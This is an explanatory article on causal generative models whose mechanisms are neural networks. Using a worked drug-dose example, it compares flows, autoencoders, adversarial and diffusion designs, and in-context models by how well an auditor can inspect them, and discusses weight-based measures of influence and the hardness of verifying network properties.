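# Opaque neural mechanisms in causal generative models

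## What a causal graph says and what it leaves out

A causal generative model is a machine learning model that imitates how variables influence one another, so that a user can simulate the effect of changing one. It combines a causal graph with a learned function for each variable. The graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and each function computes its variable's value from the values of the variables that point to it. Researchers train these models on tables of data, usually from ordinary records rather than experiments, and use them to estimate the effects of medical treatments or public policies.

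The graph is easy to read, but the function for each variable, called its mechanism, is harder to read because in most recent models it is a neural network. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold causal generative models*, Almodóvar, Elizo and colleagues (2026) propose a more readable kind of network for these functions. They write that the graph gives insight into structure, while the functional form of each mechanism remains "difficult to audit, simplify, or communicate". The functional form is the function's shape, including whether a cause raises or lowers its effect, whether the relation bends or jumps, and whether two causes alter each other's influence.

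### Structural causal models

The theory underneath is that of the structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable:

$$x_j = f_j(\mathrm{pa}(j), u_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the parents of $x_j$, the variables with an arrow into it. The function $f_j$ is the mechanism, and $u_j$ is the exogenous noise, an unobserved input that represents everything the graph leaves out. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. The values on the right of the equals sign determine the value on the left, but not the reverse, so forcing $x_j$ to a new value does not change its parents.

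Take three variables: a patient's age, the dose of a drug, and the patient's response, a recovery score from 0 to 20 where higher is better. Age influences dose, because doctors prescribe less to older patients. Age and dose both influence response. Of the patients, 70% are under 65. Without the drug the younger group scores 10 on average and the older group 8, and noise with an average of zero shifts each patient's score up or down. Now consider two mechanisms for the response:

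- In the split mechanism, each unit of dose raises the response by 2 in patients under 65 and lowers it by 1 in the rest.
- In the uniform mechanism, each unit raises the response by 1.1 in everyone.

Both mechanisms have the same graph and the same average effect, since 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. A hospital that knew only the graph and the average would give the drug to everybody, which would harm three in ten patients if the split mechanism were the true one.

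What the graph does supply is a way to break up the joint distribution of the data, into one factor for each variable given its parents:

$$p(x) = \prod_j p(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}(j))$$

For the drug, this factorization is p(age) × p(dose | age) × p(response | age, dose), which is just the chain rule of probability and holds for any three variables. A graph restricts the data through its missing arrows, and this graph has none missing. Removing the arrow from age to response would reduce the last factor to p(response | dose). That would imply that, among patients on the same dose, the distribution of responses is the same at every age, which data could refute. But the arrow from dose to response means only that the response depends on the dose in some way, so +2, −1 and +1.1 are all compatible with it.

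The factorisation relies on causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unobserved variable influences two observed ones. Suppose doctors give larger doses to frail patients, frail patients recover less well, and nobody records frailty. Frailty is then part of the noise in both dose and response, so comparing 70-year-olds on different doses partly compares frail people with fit ones. This cannot happen under causal sufficiency, because the noise terms are independent of one another. Almodóvar and colleagues make the assumption throughout, and Sick and Dürr (2025), in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, make it for most of their analysis. Both papers also assume the graph is known.

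### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels. Observational questions concern how variables are associated in the data. Interventional questions concern what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

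The observational and interventional answers can differ widely. Suppose doctors prescribe either 1 or 2 units, and give 2 units to 80% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. Under the uniform mechanism, patients on 2 units score about 2.2 points higher than patients on 1 unit, which is twice the true effect of the extra unit. The rest of the gap comes from age, because nine in ten patients on the higher dose are under 65, compared with fewer than four in ten on the lower dose.

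An intervention, written do(dose = 2), removes that distortion. It replaces the equation for dose with the constant 2 and leaves every other mechanism as it was. On the graph, this deletes the arrow from age to dose. The average response becomes

$$E[\text{response} \mid do(\text{dose}=d)] = \sum_a p(a)\, E[\text{response} \mid a, d]$$

where $a$ runs over the age groups. The observational average has the same form except that $p(a \mid d)$, the age mix among patients who happened to receive dose $d$, takes the place of $p(a)$, the age mix of all patients. For the uniform mechanism the formula gives 11.6 with everyone on 2 units and 10.5 with everyone on 1, a difference of 1.1. For the split mechanism it gives 11.6 and 10.5 as well. So even a flawless randomised trial could not tell the two apart if it reported only the average score at each dose.

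Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. For example, we might want to know what a 70-year-old who took 1 unit and scored 9 would have scored on 2 units.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The split mechanism gives 8 − 1 + u = 9, so u = 2. The uniform mechanism gives 8 + 1.1 + u = 9, so u = −0.1.
2. Change the variable: set the dose to 2 and cut the arrow into it.
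3. Recompute the response with the same noise. The split mechanism gives 8 − 2 + 2 = 8, and the uniform mechanism gives 8 + 2.2 − 0.1 = 10.1.

On one mechanism the larger dose would have set this patient back by a point, and on the other it would have helped.

| Question | Split mechanism | Uniform mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: how much higher do patients on 2 units score than patients on 1? | 4.4 | 2.2 |
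| Interventional: how much would the average score rise if everyone took 2 units instead of 1? | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Interventional, patients of 65 and over only | −1 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual: what would the 70-year-old have scored on 2 units? | 8 | 10.1 |

The first step works here because each score corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. If the hospital had recorded only "recovered" or "did not recover", many noise values would lead to the same entry, and we could not tell which one was the patient's. Almodóvar and colleagues note that for discrete outcomes one can generally only put bounds on the counterfactual, though interventional questions can still be answered. Sick and Dürr likewise restrict counterfactuals to models whose variables are all continuous.

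The top row of the table also shows that ordinary records would separate these two mechanisms, given enough older patients on each dose. The evidence exists, and the danger is that nobody looks at the part of the mechanism where it matters. (Other mechanisms fit the same data equally well and still disagree about counterfactuals, which is a harder problem.)

### From readable equations to neural networks

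Sick and Dürr distinguish research on discovering the graph of a causal model from research that starts with a graph and estimates the functional form of each mechanism. The estimated mechanisms were easy to read for a long time, because the analysts who used path diagrams, which date from the 1920s, and their successors mostly wrote linear equations. In a linear equation, the effect of a cause is a single coefficient.

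The price was rigidity, and the drug shows how bad that can get. Suppose the split mechanism is true and an analyst fits

response = a + b × (65 or over) + c × dose + noise

to a large set of the records described above. The equation has room for only one dose effect, so the fit has to compromise between +2 and −1, and with these prescribing habits the compromise comes out at exactly c = 1.1. The analyst has recovered the uniform mechanism from data that the split mechanism produced. The equation is perfectly legible and wrong about every single patient. An analyst who thought to add a separate dose effect for older patients would have caught the mistake, but somebody has to think of it first.

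Neural networks remove the need to specify a functional form, since a large enough network can approximate nearly any form, including ones no analyst would have proposed. Sick and Dürr describe the drawback as the networks' "black box character". This drawback is more serious for a causal generative model than for an ordinary predictor, because a trained causal model can answer any observational, interventional or counterfactual question about its variables without further training. Its builder may have tested a handful of those questions, but a user can ask thousands of others, and whether the answers can be trusted depends on the model's mechanisms.

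Opacity matters in practice when someone has to justify a decision, and Almodóvar and colleagues have in mind personalised medicine, public policy and economics. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that black-box models are especially hard to defend when the consequences are serious and an interpretable model is feasible. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI, which emphasises transparency, and two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. It also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful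 explanations" of a decision, according to the Commission's *Article 86* page. The Article 13 duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are. An opaque mechanism with interpretable output and good instructions might well comply with Article 13, which does not require a readable equation.

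### What an auditor asks of a mechanism

An audit here means a check by someone other than the builder that a mechanism is plausible, fits the evidence and behaves acceptably under intervention. For the drug response, an auditor would want to know at least the following.

- Does a larger dose raise or lower the response, and in whom? For the split mechanism any one-word answer is false.
- What shape does the effect have? Both mechanisms are straight lines in the dose, so the second unit does as much as the first. A pharmacologist who expects the benefit to level off would object to both.
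- Are there thresholds? The split mechanism reverses on the patient's 65th birthday. Bodies seldom change that abruptly, so the jump may be an artefact of how somebody grouped the ages, or a trace of some rule that applies from 65, such as a change in who treats the patient.
- Do the parents interact, meaning that one changes the effect of another? The split mechanism is nothing but an interaction between age and dose. Two separate charts, one of the average effect of age and one of the average effect of dose, would hide it completely.
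- What comes out at unusual inputs? Nobody in the records took more than 2 units, but nothing prevents a user from asking for do(dose = 10). The uniform mechanism then predicts an average of 21 for younger patients, on a scale that ends at 20. The split mechanism predicts −2 for older ones.

A domain expert with no training in machine learning can judge much of this if it is put in familiar terms. A geriatrician can say whether a drug that helps at 50 could plausibly do harm at 70, and anyone who knows the scale can reject a score of −2. Sick and Dürr design some of their mechanisms for such readers, showing an effect either as a coefficient that converts into an odds ratio, a measure familiar from medical statistics, or as a curve on a plot. Experts cannot check other statements, because no one can observe a patient's noise term or see the same 70-year-old take the other dose on the same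 day. Clinicians can also rarely tell from experience whether an effect is 1.1 or 1.3.

A formula is not necessarily an explanation either. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone operator had turned down after an automated credit check (the judgment is on BAILII). The Court held that the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of how the system used her data, and that a complex mathematical formula does not satisfy that right. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might satisfy it. Anyone with access to the scoring rule can work this out by running it again with other inputs. Rerunning a causal generative model with other inputs shows only what the learned mechanism returns, and whether a patient would really have responded that way depends on whether the mechanism is right.

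Plausibility can also mislead here. If a panel of doctors compared the two mechanisms for the drug, many would presumably prefer the uniform one, which gives everyone a modest benefit and has no odd reversal at 65. They would be wrong if the split mechanism is the true one. An auditor who checks the older patients' records and finds that they do worse on 2 units than on 1 has grounds to accept the split mechanism and to stop the hospital from prescribing the drug to everyone.

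## How neural networks encode each mechanism

The split and uniform mechanisms for the drug each fit on one line because a person wrote them. A causal generative model has to learn its mechanisms from records, and it stores them as network weights. The designs differ mainly in where the noise enters the network. That choice affects how a builder trains the model, whether anyone can recover a patient's noise from their score, and what an auditor finds when inspecting the model.

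### A regression network plus noise

The simplest design is the additive noise model. A network $m$ predicts the variable from its parents, and the noise shifts the prediction up or down:

$$x = m(\mathrm{pa}) + u$$

For the drug response, the network $m$ predicts a patient's score from two parent variables, age and dose. Ordinary regression trains $m$ by adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded scores. The remaining difference, or residual, is the noise, so recovering it for a counterfactual takes one subtraction, $u = x - m(\mathrm{pa})$. To simulate new patients, the model draws noise from a distribution fitted to the residuals. An auditor can examine $m$ and a histogram of the residuals. The weights may be hard to interpret, but because $m$ has only two inputs, the auditor can plot it as a surface.

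This simplicity depends on a strong restriction. The noise never passes through the network, so a larger dose shifts every 70-year-old's score by the same amount. Suppose the split mechanism is right about the averages, but older patients' scores spread out more on the larger dose, with a standard deviation of 1 on one unit and 1.5 on two. A location-scale model allows for that by multiplying the noise by a second function of the parents:

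$$x = m(\mathrm{pa}) + s(\mathrm{pa})\,u$$

The 70-year-old who scored 9 on 1 unit was 2 points above the average of 7, so $u = 2$. On 2 units the average is 6 and the spread is 1.5, so this patient would score 6 + 1.5 × 2 = 9, whereas the additive model gives 6 + 2 = 8. Both models give the same averages, but the larger dose lowers this patient's score only under the additive model.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) treats both forms as special cases of a bijective mechanism. In such a mechanism, once the parents are fixed, each noise value produces exactly one outcome and each outcome comes from exactly one noise value. Normalizing flows can learn bijective mechanisms of nearly any shape.

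### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards. In a causal model it turns noise from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, into the variable's value, and the parents control the transformation. Because the transformation is invertible, the density of any outcome follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) = p(u)\,\left|\frac{\partial f(\mathrm{pa}, u)}{\partial u}\right|^{-1}, \qquad u = f^{-1}(\mathrm{pa}, x)$$

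The derivative measures how much the function stretches the noise. Stretching spreads the same probability over a wider range, so the density falls in proportion. For an older patient on 2 units, a score of 9 corresponds to $u = 2$, where the standard bell curve has a density of 0.054. The function stretches the noise by a factor of 1.5 there, so the density of a score of 9 is 0.036. Training, by a procedure called maximum likelihood, raises this density across all the records. The flow therefore learns the whole distribution of scores at each age and dose, while a regression network learns only the average.

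*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) used flows as causal mechanisms. Earlier deep causal models could simulate interventions but had no practical way to infer an individual's noise. Running a flow backward once recovers that noise exactly.

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, chose a restricted flow that amounts to a location-scale model:

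$$x_j = e^{s_j(\cdot)}\,u_j + t_j(\cdot)$$

Both $s_j$ and $t_j$ are neural networks, and the exponential keeps the spread positive. Setting $s_j = 0$ gives the additive noise model. Stacking several such layers still produces a mechanism of this form, so an auditor has two functions to examine for each variable, one for the centre and one for the spread. But this form only shifts and stretches the noise, so it cannot capture the drug's effect if the scores form one clump without the drug and two with it, as may happen when only some patients respond. More flexible flows replace the straight line from noise to value with a learned rising curve whose shape can depend on the parents' values, so the auditor has a different curve to examine for each combination of those values.

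Khemakhem and colleagues' model is given only a causal order, in which causes come before their effects, rather than the full graph that other designs use. Each mechanism can therefore use every earlier variable, including those with no arrow into it, and the network must learn from the data that these have no direct effect. In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) instead built the graph into the network's connections. On a simulated nine-variable system, the two kinds of flow fitted the data equally well, but the average counterfactual error was 0.01 with the graph and 0.08 with only the order. Sick and Dürr's TRAM-DAGs are also flows, with a transformation structured so that people can interpret its parts.

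### Variational autoencoders

Requiring a network to be invertible takes a lot of computation when a variable has many dimensions, because every layer of a flow has to be as wide as the data. A variational autoencoder drops this requirement and uses two networks. The decoder takes the parents and a latent code $z$, which stands in for the noise, and outputs a distribution for the variable. The encoder takes the variable and its parents and estimates which codes could have produced that value.

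The exact density would require averaging over every possible code, which is usually infeasible. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on it:

$$\log p(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) \ge E_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z, \mathrm{pa})\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, \mathrm{pa})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes. The expectation is higher when the decoder can rebuild the record from its code. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the distribution the model draws codes from to simulate new cases.

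In this design, Pawlowski and colleagues split the noise into a code $z$, which goes through the decoder, and a leftover $u$, which enters in a simple invertible last step. To answer a counterfactual, the model draws a code from the encoder and then solves for the leftover exactly. Different draws can give different answers, so the result is a distribution of possible outcomes. The leftover also absorbs the encoder's errors. The model therefore reproduces a patient's actual score exactly even when the code is poor, so an exact match is not evidence that the model inferred the noise well.

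An auditor can at least examine this decoder as a function of the parents and the code. That is harder in VACA (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021), which uses graph neural networks, whose nodes pass messages along the arrows of the graph. Each observed variable gets one latent code. The encoder has no hidden layers, so a code depends only on its own variable and that variable's parents, while the decoder needs enough layers for messages to travel the longest path in the graph. In the drug example, the decoder would compute the response from the codes for age, dose and response, and no part of it takes an age of 70 and a dose of 2 and returns a score. To apply do(dose = 2), the model removes the arrow into dose, encodes the 2, and decodes again.

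Sanchez-Martin and colleagues say that VACA's decoder "does not aim to approximate the causal structural equations". They aim only for the model's answers to match those the equations would give, so an auditor can check only the answers. Two of VACA's three authors later worked with Javaloy on causal normalizing flows and compared the two models. On a simulated three-variable system, they measured an average counterfactual error of 4.19 for VACA and 0.13 for the flow.

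### Adversarial and other implicit generators

An implicit generator produces samples but cannot compute how probable a given record is. The best-known kind is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns noise into fake records and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce records that the discriminator misclassifies as real, and training continues until the discriminator can no longer reliably separate the two.

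Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, connected the generator's parts to match the causal graph. If $X$ and $Y$ both cause $Z$, the part that produces $Z$ receives the generated $X$ and $Y$ and a separate noise input. The discriminator compares complete records, so no mechanism is scored separately. They demonstrated this on photographs of faces, first training a generator for yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "moustache", then another for the image given the labels. With an arrow from male to moustache, selecting generated faces with moustaches yields men. Applying do(moustache = 1) leaves the mix of men and women unchanged, and the model generated women with moustaches, a combination absent from its training data.

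Other implicit models train without a discriminator. Causal generative neural networks (CGNN), from 2018, compare statistics of generated and real samples instead. Neural causal models, from 2021, also use plain feedforward networks as mechanisms. They let two variables share a noise input to represent an unobserved common cause, which relaxes the assumption of causal sufficiency.

These generators are closest in form to the structural equation, since each mechanism is a function that takes parents and noise and returns a value. But the function only runs forwards, so it can't recover the noise from the value. One can keep drawing noise until the output matches a patient's record, which works for a few yes-or-no variables but is infeasible for an image. Pawlowski and colleagues proposed training an encoder alongside the generator to approximate the inverse. They did not test this, but report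 that Dash and Sharma later used it to get comparable results on images of digits. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of the field, presents flows and variational autoencoders as the alternatives that make counterfactuals tractable.

The missing density also makes an implicit generator harder to audit than a flow. An auditor can compute the density a flow assigns to each patient it was not trained on, but can only check an implicit generator by sampling synthetic patients and comparing them as a group with real ones.

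### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, became causal mechanisms in the work of Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries*. They train one diffusion model for each variable. A training step takes a recorded value $x$ and mixes in a random amount of noise:

$$x^t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

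$\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the original value is left at the last step. The network receives $x^t$, the parents and $t$, and must predict the noise $\varepsilon$ that was mixed in. Suppose a patient's score, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is 1.2. With $\alpha_t = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = -0.4$, the mixture $x^t$ is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.25. Given this mixture, the parents (the patient's age and dose) and the step number, the network should output −0.4.

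To generate a response, the model starts from pure noise $z$ and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, calling the same network at every step:

$$x^{t-1} = \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\,x^t - \hat\varepsilon(x^t, \mathrm{pa}, t)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$$

Chao and colleagues use a version with no further randomness, so $z$ and the parents together determine the response. To compute a counterfactual, they run the steps in reverse with the patient's actual dose to obtain $z$, then forwards with the new dose.

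The network here is small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 256 units, or roughly 100,000 weights for a variable with two parents. Each pass through it returns an estimate of added noise, so plotting its output against dose would not show the effect of the dose. The mechanism is the result of the whole chain of passes, and an auditor has to run all of them to learn what the model returns for one patient on one dose.

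The backward run is also inexact. Undoing a step exactly requires the network's output at the point the calculation is about to reach, but the standard method uses its output at the current point instead. Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, call the accumulated error structural reconstruction error. Smaller steps reduce it, but more training data does not remove it. Their model, BELM-MDCM, combines the network's outputs from two neighbouring steps so that the backward run is the exact algebraic inverse of the forward one. They also use diffusion only for the variables that need it and simpler mechanisms for the rest, which would reduce an auditor's work.

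Encoding a record and decoding it with the same parents measures the round-trip error. If a score of 9 comes back as 8.8, a counterfactual difference of 0.1 means little. Chao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the largest round-trip error also bounds the counterfactual error. One condition is that the recovered noise is statistically independent of the parents, which an exact inverse doesn't ensure. The additive model also has no round-trip error, because it subtracts a prediction and adds it back, but it gave the 70-year-old 8 points where the location-scale mechanism gives 9.

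*TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of mechanism. For numerical variables with parents, it uses a diffusion model with 500 to 2,000 steps, depending on the dataset. For categorical ones, it uses boosted trees, which are small decision trees whose outputs add up to a probability for each category. Hundreds of these trees are hard to interpret together, even though each is easy to read alone. The model draws a category according to the probabilities, so an individual's record does not correspond to a single noise value. According to the abstract, *TabSCM* supports "exact counterfactual queries", but its sampling procedure draws fresh noise each time, which answers interventional questions, and the paper has only one sentence on recovering an individual's noise.

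TabSCM can also learn the graph from data, but the resulting mechanisms may be predictive without being causal. For Californian housing data, Jacob and colleagues computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and found that longitude and median house value contribute most to a district's predicted latitude. They consider this mechanism plausible, but raising house prices would not change a district's latitude, even if prices help predict it.

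### One network per variable or one for all

Most of these designs give each variable its own network, so an auditor can inspect the response mechanism separately, and a builder can replace it with a formula without changing the others. The networks can also train in parallel. In one experiment by Chao and colleagues, their model trained about seven times faster than the flow of Khemakhem and colleagues and nine times faster than VACA. On a table of 252,000 loan applications, Jacob and colleagues trained TabSCM in 17 minutes. TabDiff, which fits a single diffusion model to the whole table and uses no causal graph, took 33 hours.

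However, the separate parts have to work together. If the dose network generates doses that are slightly too high, the response network receives inputs unlike those in its training data and adds errors of its own. Javaloy and colleagues cite this problem and the number of parameters as reasons for training one network on all the variables. TabSCM's results provide some support for this concern. On US census data, its error in reproducing the correlations between columns was 5.1%, compared with 1.6% for TabDiff, although TabSCM did better on the loan data.

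In a causal normalizing flow, one network converts a whole record into a whole set of noise values. A mask sets to zero every connection that has no counterpart in the graph. Javaloy and colleagues explain the choice of direction with a chain of three variables:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + u_2, \qquad x_3 = 3x_2 + u_3$$

Written only in terms of noise, the last equation becomes $x_3 = 6u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3$. A network that computes this in one step connects $u_1$ directly to $x_3$, so its structure no longer shows that the influence runs through $x_2$. The equation for the noise, $u_3 = x_3 - 3x_2$, involves only the variable and its parent, so a single masked layer from values to noise respects the graph by construction. This design did best in their tests.

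Because the model has no separate equation for $x_2$ to delete, it applies do($x_2$ = 5) by setting $u_2$ to the value that makes $x_2$ equal 5, here $5 - 2x_1$, and leaving $u_1$ and $u_3$ unchanged. This method requires that 5 be a value $x_2$ could have taken without the intervention.

An auditor can evaluate the mechanism for $x_3$ by supplying values of $x_2$ and $u_3$ and reading the output, but cannot separate that mechanism from the rest of the network. Hidden units may help compute several variables at once, so correcting the weights behind one mechanism can alter another.

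### When the variable is an image

Pawlowski and colleagues designed their models with images in mind. In one experiment, the thickness of a handwritten digit's strokes influences its brightness, and both influence the picture. They simulated the data themselves, so the true mechanisms are known. For brightness $i$ and thickness $t$, the mechanism is

$$i = 64 + 191\,\sigma(2t - 5 + 0.5u)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An auditor could hope to get this formula back from a trained network. For the picture there is nothing comparable to find, because the true mechanism is an image-editing program that thickens strokes and adjusts brightness, and even a small digit has hundreds of pixels, each with its own dependence on the parents.

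The practical substitute is to look at what changes. With a fixed spread for each pixel, the counterfactual image is the original plus the difference between two decoded images:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \big[\mu(z, \text{new parents}) - \mu(z, \text{old parents})\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the decoder's average image. Fine detail in the original survives, and the bracket is itself an image that a specialist can judge. In a model of brain scans, age and sex affect the image through two other variables, the volume of the brain and the volume of its ventricles (fluid-filled cavities). Raising the age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the folds of the cortex stayed in place. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest checking such a counterfactual approximately against a second scan of the same person some years later.

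For the digits, the model's output could be compared against the truth. After an increase in thickness, the average pixel error was 17.6 for the full model, 31.8 without the arrow from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 when the picture did not depend on either. So a mistake in a small upstream mechanism, which an auditor can read, measurably increases the error in images produced by a mechanism that nobody can read.

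Researchers have since used diffusion models for the same task. *DiffPO* (2024), a paper on a diffusion model for predicting treatment outcomes, lists Diff-SCM and CausalDiffAE as earlier models for generating counterfactual images. Chao and colleagues note that Diff-SCM handles only the case where a label causes an image, and that it does poorly on complex photographs.

### Models that take the dataset as input

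Some recent models may contain no mechanism for the data. Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their developers train them on a very large number of simulated datasets. For each dataset, a simulator invents a causal system, generates a table from it and calculates the true effect of an intervention. The network learns to predict that effect from the table. A hospital could then input its own records and get an estimate of a drug's effect without further training, which is called in-context learning.

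The weights are the same for every hospital and every drug, so they cannot encode this drug's mechanism. Something like that mechanism may form in the network's internal activity while it processes the table, but training rewards only the final answer, so it does not require this. An auditor can plot the predicted response at a series of doses, but the curve depends on the records supplied as well as the weights, so it may change if the hospital omits some records. Neither model returns a noise value for the 70-year-old, so neither can answer the counterfactual question. Do-PFN also does not take a causal graph as input, so it is not a causal generative model as defined here, though it can be used for some of the same tasks.

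| Design | Noise recovery | Exact density? | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression network plus additive noise | Exact, by subtraction | Yes, given a noise distribution | One function of the parents and a histogram of the noise |
| Normalizing flow, one per variable | Exact, by running the network backwards | Yes | A curve from noise to value for each setting of the parents |
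| Masked flow for all variables | Exact, in one pass | Yes | The same curves, but from partly shared weights |
| Variational autoencoder, one per variable | Approximate, through an encoder | No, a lower bound | A decoder that takes the parents and a latent code |
| VACA | Approximate, through an encoder | No, a lower bound | Answers to queries; the decoder does not represent the equations |
| Adversarial or other implicit generator | None built in; approximate with an added encoder | No | A function of parents and noise, and samples from it |
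| Diffusion model | Approximate, or exact with BELM-MDCM | Not directly | The result of a whole chain of network passes |
| Boosted trees for categories (TabSCM) | No single value to recover | Yes, as category probabilities | Many small trees and the probabilities they produce |
| In-context model | None | Varies | Answers for one particular dataset |

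## Inspecting a trained mechanism through its weights, derivatives and plots

Suppose a hospital trains a regression network $m$ to predict the drug response from age and dose, then gives an auditor the file containing the network's weights. The weights determine the function completely, so it seems natural to start by reading them. The auditor can also enter any age and dose and see what score the network outputs.

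### The weights

Many different sets of weights produce the same function. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to it and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network then adds up these outputs. Because the order of addition does not matter, the hidden units can be rearranged along with their weights without changing the function, and ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways.

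The most common kind of bend, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, also allows rescaling. It returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any positive number $a$

$$w_2 \max(0,\; w_1 x + b) = \frac{w_2}{a}\,\max(0,\; a w_1 x + a b)$$

With $a = 8$, a unit with an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 4 becomes a unit with an input weight of 4 and an output weight of 0.5. The two networks give the same output for every patient, but an auditor who used the input weight to measure how much the dose matters would get an answer eight times as large from the second network as from the first.

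Some researchers do use input weights this way. NOTEARS+ and DAGMA are methods that learn a causal graph from data along with the functions. They treat the overall size of a variable's first-layer weights as the strength of its arrow, and delete arrows whose strength falls below a cutoff. Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024), in *DAGMA-DCE*, proved two lemmas about this measure:

- In networks whose units use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, a variable's first-layer weights can be as small as you like while the function's derivative with respect to that variable is as large as you like.
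- In ReLU networks, one can give a variable's first-layer weights any positive size and adjust the later layers so that the function stays exactly the same. (The variable must have some non-zero weight to begin with.)

For example, the function 4000 σ(0.001 × dose) − 2000, where σ is the sigmoid, has an input weight of only 0.001 but rises by almost exactly one point per unit of dose.

Waxman and colleagues concede that training may seldom produce networks as extreme as those in the sigmoid lemma, so they also simulated a linear system with 10 variables and about 20 arrows. The true strength of an arrow in a linear system is its coefficient, and the coefficients here had absolute values between 0.5 and 2. They fitted DAGMA with several settings of its penalty on extra arrows and kept the setting that came closest to the truth. The resulting graph had only one wrong arrow, but some strengths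 were too high and others too low, with no obvious pattern. Their own method, DAGMA-DCE, measures strength by the function's derivatives instead. It recovered the whole graph on the same system, with strengths close to the coefficients. The two methods train different networks, so the training may explain part of the gap. The lemmas show that the problem would remain even with a perfect fit.

So the size of a weight does not measure influence, although if every weight leading from a parent is zero, that parent has no effect on the output. *EML-CD* (Asanuma, 2026) cites the lemmas for the broader claim that recovering mechanisms from network weights is ill-posed. That seems right if it means that a function has no unique set of weights. An auditor can still learn about the function by evaluating the network, because reordering and rescaling do not change the score it returns for a given patient.

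### Proving that a property holds everywhere

Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that a larger dose never lowers the predicted response, for any age from 18 to 95 and any dose from 0 to 2 units. This property is called monotonicity. Evaluating the network at a thousand points can't prove it, because the network could violate it between those points. Programs called verifiers try either to prove such a property or to find a counterexample.

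In the worst case this is hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. NP-complete means that a solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three terms to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

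$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if any of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Monotonicity is no easier. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, starts from a network $g(z)$ that is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. He then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1:

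$$M(z, t) = \max(0,\; g(z) - t)$$

If $g$ is zero everywhere, so is $M$, and raising $t$ never lowers $M$. If $g$ is positive anywhere, raising $t$ there lowers $M$. Checking monotonicity therefore solves the puzzle. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) already proved this result for ReLU networks. Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard for sigmoid networks, and probably harder. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard in general even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

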